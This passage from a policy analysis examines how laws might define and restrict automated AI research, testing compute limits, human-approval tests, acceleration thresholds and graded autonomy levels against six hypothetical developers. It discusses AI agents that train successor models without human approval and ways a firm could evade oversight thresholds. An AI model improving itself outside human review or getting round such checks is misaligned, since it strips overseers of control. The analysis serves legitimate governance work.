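For example, if an unnecessary report costs $1 million and a missing one costs $99 million, the government should require the report whenever the probability that it is needed is above 1%. If an unnecessary pause in research costs $10 billion and failing to pause when necessary costs $30 billion, the government should require a pause only when that probability is above 25%. These figures are invented, and realistic ones would be very hard to estimate, but the formula shows why a weak forecast can justify requiring a report without justifying a pause.

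Who makes the forecast also matters. A company that wanted to avoid a duty could choose whichever of two reasonable extrapolation methods predicted slower progress, and nobody could prove the forecast wrong until the period it covered had passed.

### Training compute as a precedent

Lawmakers have already tried to set thresholds for gradual AI progress by using training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. The EU chose its figure in 2023, when only a few models, probably including GPT-4, had used that much compute. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 made the 10²⁶ figure prominent before any known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators used the same figure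 in SB 53.

Compute was an attractive basis for thresholds because a developer can calculate it before training from the planned size of the run, while dangerous abilities may show up only in tests of the finished model. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. And because runs large enough to reach the thresholds are very expensive, the thresholds did not affect students and small companies.

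Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the best models grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and Anthropic used this estimate in its 2025 policy. At that rate, models would reach a threshold set at ten times the compute of the largest model in about 19 months. By mid-2025, more than 30 models had probably passed the EU's compute threshold.

Meanwhile, developers learned to do more with less compute. Epoch AI also estimated that better algorithms were worth about a 2.8-fold increase in compute each year. At that rate, a developer needs only a tenth of the original compute for the same result after about 27 months. DeepSeek's V3 model shows the effect. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) that are active at a time and by the number of tokens in the training data:

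6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold. It then built R1 from V3 with fairly little further training, and in January 2025 R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. By then, the EU's threshold covered many ordinary models but missed a very capable one.

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that the number is only a first filter, which identifies models that deserve further attention and does not prove that they are dangerous. The AI Act lets a company argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even if it is above the threshold. It also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

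This defence is convincing for reports and assessments, where including a harmless model does little damage. It is weaker for a ban, which would stop a harmless model altogether. The precedent also depends on having something simple to count. A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will use before it starts, but there is no comparable unit for measuring autonomy.

### The speed-limit reply

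Laws often set useful thresholds on continuous quantities. A car travelling at 31 miles per hour is hardly more dangerous than one travelling at 30, but a 30-mile-per-hour limit still works because it lets drivers and police agree on what is allowed. The heap argument does not undermine the limit, since the legislature has decided that the next mile per hour makes a legal difference. Voting ages and tax bands work the same way.

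This reply is correct, so gradual progress alone is no objection to regulating automated AI research. It is harder to say whether a threshold could work as well as a speed limit. Speed limits stay useful for decades because the danger of a given speed changes slowly. Police can also measure a car's speed without the driver's help.

Fast change makes a fixed number in a statute less useful, but a legislature could let an agency revise an AI threshold, much as many countries adjust tax bands for inflation. The agency would have to work quickly, because if METR's current trend continued, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow tenfold between annual reviews.

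Company control of the evidence is a more serious problem, although not unique to AI. Car manufacturers supply much of the evidence about their own emissions. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official tests and limit pollution properly only during them. Researchers in the United States helped to expose this by measuring exhaust on the road, which they could do because the cars were on sale. Outsiders cannot buy an unreleased AI model or watch it work inside a company.

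METR gained access to Anthropic, but only by invitation and subject to the company's redactions. A regulator with a legal right to inspect models and records would be much better placed to enforce a numerical threshold. Without that right, it would have to rely on companies to report their own measurements.

### A possible jump at the end

The last steps to full automation may be large. By Amdahl's law, automating the last few human tasks could speed up research far more than any earlier step did, and the resulting AI could then speed it up again. Step 2 of the heap argument would then be clearly wrong, because automating one more task would make an enormous difference.

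Cotra describes another important change, "adequacy", which is the point at which machines can just barely produce something without people. Today, output in every major part of the economy would fall to zero if all the people disappeared. In AI research, reaching adequacy might have almost no effect on speed at first, since an automated process that made 1% of the usual progress would qualify. But it would be the first time the research could continue without people, and a law that measured only acceleration would miss it.

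Researchers disagree about how likely a jump is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil estimated a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Even the lower probability is high enough to matter for legislation, because some safeguards take a long time to prepare.

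METR's findings do not settle the question. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled while people were still essential, so some of the acceleration came before full automation. Cotra argues that the acceleration could now compound very quickly, but the remaining human work or a shortage of compute could limit it.

The natural place for a threshold would be just before a sudden jump in progress, but legislators would probably learn where that was only after a company had passed it. Anyone who takes the possibility of a jump seriously would therefore have to set the threshold well before AI takes over the last human task, and accept that it might apply for years to companies whose progress remains gradual.

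## How could a definition spare routine uses and catch autonomous research?

A threshold set well before full automation needs a definition that separates ordinary uses of AI from research that no longer needs people. Drafters could try to do this in at least seven ways, but each fails in some cases.

### What makes a good legal definition?

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, proposed six criteria, which he drew from EU and US law and from good legislative practice:

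- The definition leaves out cases that need no regulation.
- It covers all the cases that do.
- It is precise, so anyone can tell whether a case falls under it.
- People without expert knowledge can understand it.
- Companies and officials can apply it with little effort, using information they normally have.
- It keeps working as technology changes.

These criteria often conflict. A ban on "AI used to improve AI" is easy to understand and would last for decades, but it would cover nearly every AI company. A ban on agents that merge more than 50 code changes a night is precise and easy to apply but could be out of date within a year.

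Schuett also argued that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set the scope of a law, because it includes too many harmless systems. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, later reviewed 100 legal definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a pocket calculator. A law on "AI used in AI research" would have this problem with both uses of the term.

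Schuett's alternative is to describe how a system is made, what people use it for or what it can do, and preferably to combine these. One of his sample definitions describes recursive self-improvement as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". A short, intuitive definition like this can be both too broad and too narrow, since it would cover a chess program that improves by playing against itself but leave out separate systems that build a new model together.

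The Aspen Digital handbook *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, March 2026) compares the most influential legal definitions of AI. It points out that related terms, such as "developer" or "high-risk system", often matter as much as the definition of AI. In a law on automated research, those terms would include "improve", "approve" and "human review", which the current bills mostly leave undefined.

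In the handbook's online version, Garcia and Tursman argue that it is sometimes better not to define AI. A law can instead regulate conduct or harm, whatever technology is involved. Their example is early US telecommunications law. Legislators wrote it with telephone calls in mind, which made data networks hard to classify when they appeared.

A law on automated research could take this route by, for example, forbidding a company to use a frontier model internally unless its staff can explain how they built it. A company with well-reviewed coding agents would pass, and one whose agents had built a model that nobody understood would fail, even though the law never mentioned automation. The approach works less well for concerns about speed, because a limit on how fast capabilities could grow would also limit progress that people made without automation.

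### Rules and standards

A 30-mile-per-hour limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Legislators or officials decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write. Standards take more work to use, because people have to predict what a court would decide, and then the court has to decide it.

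The choice between a detailed rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how often people will apply the law. Suppose a rule costs $20 million to write and $10,000 per use, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $100,000 per use. The rule costs $18 million more at the start but saves $90,000 per use, so it becomes cheaper after 200 uses. A law applied to every experiment would reach 200 uses within days, but one applied once a year to each of five frontier developers would take 40 years, so a standard would make more sense in the second case.

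Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how detailed a law should be is a separate question from whether it should be a rule or a standard. A rule can be crude, and a court can apply a standard in fine detail. Using a number also does not guarantee the certainty of a rule. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress looks like a speed limit, but the company and METR could not say with confidence whether Anthropic's July models had crossed it. If a law used this threshold, companies would have to guess what a regulator would later decide, as they would under a standard.

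### Six cases and seven definitions

The table describes six hypothetical frontier developers. The last two columns give the share of each developer's research compute that AI systems use and the developer's pace of progress, where 1 is the pace without AI.

| Case | What happens | Compute used by AI | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | A model writes solutions to problems that people chose, a program checks the answers, and staff approve the dataset | 25% | 1.1 |
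| Web filter | A model rates web pages for training, and staff set the cut-off and approve the selection | 2% | 1.1 |
| Reviewed code | Agents write most of the code, and an engineer reads and approves every change | 5% | 1.5 |
| Overnight agents | Staff choose the experiments. Agents run them overnight and merge any code change that passes automated tests | 30% | 1.8 |
| Weekly sign-off | Agents choose the questions and do most of the work, and staff repair their mistakes. Each Friday a director signs a two-page summary and the week's changes go into use | 40% | 2.5 |
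| Closed cycle | In a small pilot, agents choose questions, run experiments and train a successor, which starts the next round without approval. Staff do the company's other research | 10% | 1.2 |

A good definition would leave the first three companies alone and restrict the last two. The closed cycle belongs in the restricted group despite its small size, because its owner could expand it tenfold by giving it the rest of the chips. A light duty, such as a report, seems right for the overnight agents. People who worry only about speed might sort the cases differently.

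Each option needs specific wording before anyone can test it:

| Option | Wording tested |
|---|---|
| Activity list | AI may not run AI experiments or train models without a licence. Generating data, filtering data and code assistance are exempt |
| Human approval | AI may not change a model, or the code and data for training it, without a person's explicit approval |
| Substitution | Restrictions begin when AI could do the work of the company's whole research staff |
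| Acceleration | Restrictions begin when progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without AI |
| Compute limit | AI systems may use at most 20% of the company's research compute |
| Graded levels | Level 1: people set tasks and check results (no duty). Level 2: AI works unchecked on tasks people set (report). Level 3: AI also chooses the tasks (licence). Level 4: AI needs no people (ban until a regulator approves) |
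| Reporting | The company reports its uses of AI in research every three months, and an agency decides later which to restrict |

The results below are this reference's own analysis. "Missed" means that a definition fails to restrict a case it should restrict.

| Option | Maths problems | Web filter | Reviewed code | Overnight agents | Weekly sign-off | Closed cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
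| Activity list | Spared | Spared | Spared | Unclear | Restricted | Restricted |
| Human approval | Spared | Spared | Spared | Restricted | Missed | Restricted |
| Substitution | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared | Missed | Missed |
| Acceleration | Spared | Spared | Spared | Spared | Restricted | Missed |
| Compute limit | Wrongly restricted | Spared | Spared | Restricted | Restricted | Missed |
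| Graded levels | Spared | Spared | Spared | Report | Unclear | Restricted |
| Reporting | Report | Report | Report | Report | Missed at first | Missed at first |

### A list of activities with exemptions

A list of uses is easy to apply because companies know what they use AI for. It also comes closest to the distinction Amodei wanted between routine jobs and building a successor.

It is unclear whether the overnight agents are exempt because they do an exempt activity and a restricted one at once. An agent that edits the training code is giving code assistance, but it is also running an experiment when it trains a small model to test the edit before merging it. The drafter could fix this by exempting AI-written code only when a person reads each change before it enters the shared code. The company would then need a licence for the overnight merges but not for reviewed code.

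The list does well in the table partly because it was written with these six cases in mind. New methods would be harder to cover. If models began to learn continuously from their daily work, with no separate training run, a company could argue that it was neither running experiments nor training a model. An agency could update the list, but companies would have an incentive to describe new work as one of the exempt activities. It would help to add a general condition that an exemption applies only if a person chose the task and decided whether to use the result.

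### Human approval

The best-known approval test comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Those who signed their statement included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

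IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five limits. The first would rule out systems that can replicate or improve themselves unless they have "explicit human approval and assistance". Improvement includes creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities".

A small classifier that filters web pages is much less capable than the model that labelled its examples, so creating it would not count as improvement under the statement. The word "assistance" makes the test stricter than the one in the table, because a director who only signs a summary has approved the work but not assisted with it. But the statement does not specify how much assistance is enough, so a company could have an employee contribute something trivial.

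The red line also concerns what a system is able to do, so a company whose agents could train a successor might cross it even if the company never let them, unless its security controls count as making the agents unable to do so. The signatories called for methods to put the red lines into practice, for governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, and for developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They did not present the statement as a draft law.

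The test in the table misses the weekly sign-off because the director's signature counts as approval. Research on driving suggests that such approval is a weak check even when the person means well. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a "problem of passivity", in which people find it harder to watch a task than to do it and respond poorly once their attention has wandered.

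The commissions also set conditions for a car that hands control back to a person. The car must signal clearly, give the person enough time to understand the situation, and reduce the danger if the person does not respond, at least by stopping. An approval test for research could adopt similar conditions. The company would have to tell the approver exactly what would change and allow time to study it, and the work would have to stop if the approver did not answer. Comprehension audits could check whether the approver had understood.

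Proper approval takes a lot of work. If agents propose 200 changes a night and each takes 20 minutes to review, the company needs about 67 hours of review for each night's changes, or more than eight people working eight-hour days. The company could reduce this work by approving limits in advance, for example by letting the overnight agents merge changes that affect only small test models and that it can reverse the next morning.

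### Could AI replace the research staff?

A substitution test is easy to understand, and versions of it appear in policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon. The version in the table misses both dangerous cases. Staff at the company with weekly sign-off still repair the agents' mistakes, so AI could not replace them. The closed cycle runs without people but does worse research than the company's staff. The problem in both cases is that nobody controls the work, but the test only compares its quality.

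Clymer and colleagues' first threshold, which compares losing the AI agents with laying off half the technical staff, would apply earlier. Suppose a company produces 100 units of research a year, and would produce 55 without its agents or 60 with half its technical staff. It has crossed the threshold, because losing the agents would reduce its output more than the layoffs would.

The threshold is hard to reach while agents need people to direct them, because laying off half the staff also makes the agents less productive. Once people contribute little, the company would lose little from the layoffs and would cross the threshold easily. But coding agents whose work people review could also cross it if they were valuable enough.

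The second threshold that Clymer and colleagues propose is the point where AI could rapidly improve by itself until it had catastrophic capabilities. A definition using this threshold would spare reviewed code, however valuable the code became. Whether it covered the closed cycle would depend on a forecast of how much and how quickly the cycle could improve AI.

A drafter could repair the substitution test by applying it to each job separately. The law would require evidence on whether AI can choose questions, run experiments and judge results without people, and restrictions would begin when AI could do all three, even badly. A regulator could get some of this evidence by having randomly chosen teams work without agents for a few weeks. The company would lose research time, and the trial might exaggerate the agents' importance because people would be out of practice.

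### Faster progress

The acceleration test misses the closed cycle because the pilot is too small to affect the whole company's pace. Even a large closed cycle could be slow if it had to wait for chips. The obvious fix is to add a separate trigger for research that needs no people, whatever its speed.

The test could also start to restrict code that people review. If better agents raised that company's pace from 1.5 to 2, the company would cross the threshold even though its engineers still read and approved every change. That result suits a government that wants time to prepare for new capabilities, but not one whose aim is to keep people in control.

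To work as a rule, the test would have to specify the benchmarks, the comparison period and the statistical method, since METR's results for Anthropic depended heavily on the method. But once these were fixed, companies could neglect the chosen benchmarks to make their progress appear slower.

### A limit on compute

A regulator can count chips more easily than it can assess autonomy, but the amount of compute that AI systems use is a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Writing sixteen solutions to each of several million maths problems takes a lot of computing, so the limit restricts a company that does this even though its staff chose the task and approved the result. The limit does not restrict the closed cycle, which uses only 10%.

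The drafter could count only the compute that AI systems decide how to use. The maths problems would then be exempt, because people set the task. The drafter could also set the limit at zero for training runs that AI starts without approval, which would cover the closed cycle at any size. Both changes would make the limit harder to check, because an inspector would have to find out who made each decision, not just count chips.

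A percentage limit also allows agents more compute as a company grows. If a company's compute tripled in a year, agents that stayed at 20% would be using the equivalent of 60% of the previous year's total. An absolute limit would avoid this, but better algorithms would still let agents do more with the same chips. Compute is more useful for deciding which companies a law covers. IDAIS proposed a similar use for it in registration.

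### Graded levels

Cars are the most developed example of graded automation. The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), which are summarised in its *Automated Driving* (2014). The levels depend on whether the driver or the car steers and controls speed, monitors the road, and takes over when something goes wrong. The most important boundary is between level 2, where the car can steer and brake while the driver watches the road, and level 3, where the car also watches the road but the driver must take over on request.

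SAE International described its levels as "technical rather than legal", and Britain did not copy them into law. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted for over two years and heard strong demand for one clear line between cars that need a person's attention and cars that do not. Parliament adopted such a line in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, under which a car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car passes the self-driving test if its maker intended it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally.

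The Act combines a rule with something closer to a standard. Parliament defined "autonomously" in the Act but required only an "acceptably safe standard" of driving. According to the official explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the Secretary of State must clarify that standard by publishing safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

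The test also depends on circumstances, so a car might pass it on a motorway in daylight but not in a city. A regulator could similarly allow a company's AI agents to tune low-level code without supervision, for example, but require people to approve any training run for a successor.

Driving is a poor model for research. The task that SAE International's levels describe includes steering and deciding when to change lanes, but even a level 5 car goes where a person tells it to go. A fully autonomous research system would also choose what to research, so a scale for research needs a level above level 5.

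Carmakers and AI companies would also have opposite incentives. A carmaker wants its cars to count legally as "self-driving" because it can then sell a car whose user does not have to watch the road. An AI company would want to avoid the label "autonomous" if it brought restrictions. If the law copied the Act's wording, the company could pay someone to watch a screen and argue that its research was monitored.

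Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) applies autonomy levels to AI agents in general, but its purpose is to decide who pays when an agent causes harm. Users would be mainly responsible at levels 1 and 2, and responsibility would move towards developers at higher levels. Interface argues that this would encourage developers to build in approval steps, since giving users more control would reduce the developers' liability. It also acknowledges that researchers do not yet have good tests of an agent's autonomy.

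The table doesn't make clear which level the weekly sign-off belongs to, because the agents choose the tasks but the director formally approves them. The company would claim Level 2 and a regulator would probably argue for Level 3. The drafter could settle this by assigning levels according to who proposes the tasks and who can intervene during the work. That would put the company at Level 3, because the agents propose the tasks and nobody watches their work before Friday. The boundaries between levels would still be open to dispute, and one company might have teams at all four levels.

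### Reports now, restrictions later

Legislators could also require companies to report how they use AI in research and let an agency decide which uses to restrict. Companies would have to report routine uses too, but the burden would be small, and the agency could revise its restrictions as research methods changed.

US law makes it somewhat harder than it used to be to leave the definition to an agency. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court recognised that a statute can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, though Congress would need to grant that power clearly. Cavello and colleagues therefore probably go too far when they conclude that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies.

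In August 2026, IFP proposed giving an agency a similar role. The proposal's "if-then" version of pacing begins by identifying the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving more customers, building applications, making its models safer or helping society prepare for new capabilities. Ordinary coding agents would not be affected unless they were part of an activity that IFP's analysis had identified as dangerous.

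IFP leaves the definition open. It recommends that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop guidelines on thresholds, levels of human oversight and the division of resources between capabilities and safety. It does not think current automation justifies putting such a plan into effect, but it sees much of the value in government and industry working out their response beforehand.

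An imprecise threshold is more tolerable under this proposal because the consequence of crossing it is fairly mild. A company that crossed it by mistake could still earn money from its chips by serving customers. But the incentives might be too weak to deter a company that expected an enormous advantage from building a successor system first. IFP also opposes legally requiring companies to disclose most figures on research automation, and would limit mandatory disclosure to matters such as risk management and incidents. The agency might therefore lack the data it needed to set the thresholds.

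A reporting duty still needs to define what it covers. IFP cites the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill from June 2026 that would cover internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research "when unprompted". The words "when unprompted" exclude most coding agents, which work on request. They could also exclude a closed cycle that an employee started months earlier with a single instruction. A better test would be whether people chose the later steps.

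Under a reporting rule, both the weekly sign-off and the closed cycle can continue until the agency acts. If the first report arrives after three months and the agency needs another six to issue a restriction, the closed cycle runs for nine months. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow almost sixfold in that time. The law could instead require a company to give notice and wait 30 days before it lets AI choose research questions or start training runs. The wait would delay even harmless projects by a month, and the agency would need enough expert staff to review each notice in time.

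### Combining the options

A law that applied when a company met either the human-approval test or the acceleration test would restrict both the weekly sign-off, which the approval test misses, and the closed cycle, which the acceleration test misses. It would still spare the maths problems, the web filter and the reviewed code.

Adding tests in this way also adds errors. Suppose each test detects 80% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law that applied when either test was met would cover 96% of the dangerous projects but also 19% of the harmless ones. If a project had to meet both tests, the law would cover only 1% of the harmless projects but just 64% of the dangerous ones. Applying the law when either test is met therefore suits a reporting duty, where mistakes do little harm. Under a ban, requiring both tests would spare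 more harmless projects but let more than a third of the dangerous ones continue.

Drafters can also use different options for different parts of a law. Compute could determine which companies the law covers. An absolute threshold for total research compute would exclude students and small software firms but include a laboratory that sold nothing. Covered companies would then report their uses of AI, in categories that an agency could update. A narrower definition would trigger restrictions, for example:

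> Autonomous AI research is research in which AI systems choose changes to a frontier model or its successor, make them, and use them in further research, unless a person who understands each important change has accepted it first.

Under this definition, the maths problems, web filter and reviewed code would only need to be reported because people choose the tasks, as would the overnight agents because staff choose the experiments. The closed cycle would face restrictions at any size. The weekly sign-off would too, unless the director could explain the important changes, which seems unlikely if the director has read only two pages.

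The definition relies on the words "understands" and "important", so it is partly a standard. Companies would not always know in advance whether their reviewers understood enough, and a regulator would have to pay for audits to find out. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples, such as a list of changes that are always important, but companies would then have a reason to divide large changes into smaller ones. Each added part of the law also gives companies more to dispute. A developer might split its chips between two subsidiaries to stay below the compute threshold, so the law would have to count related companies together.

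Even a perfect definition would not slow down a company with enough knowledgeable reviewers. If the legislature also wanted to limit speed, it would have to add an acceleration test, which would lead to disputes over how to measure acceleration.
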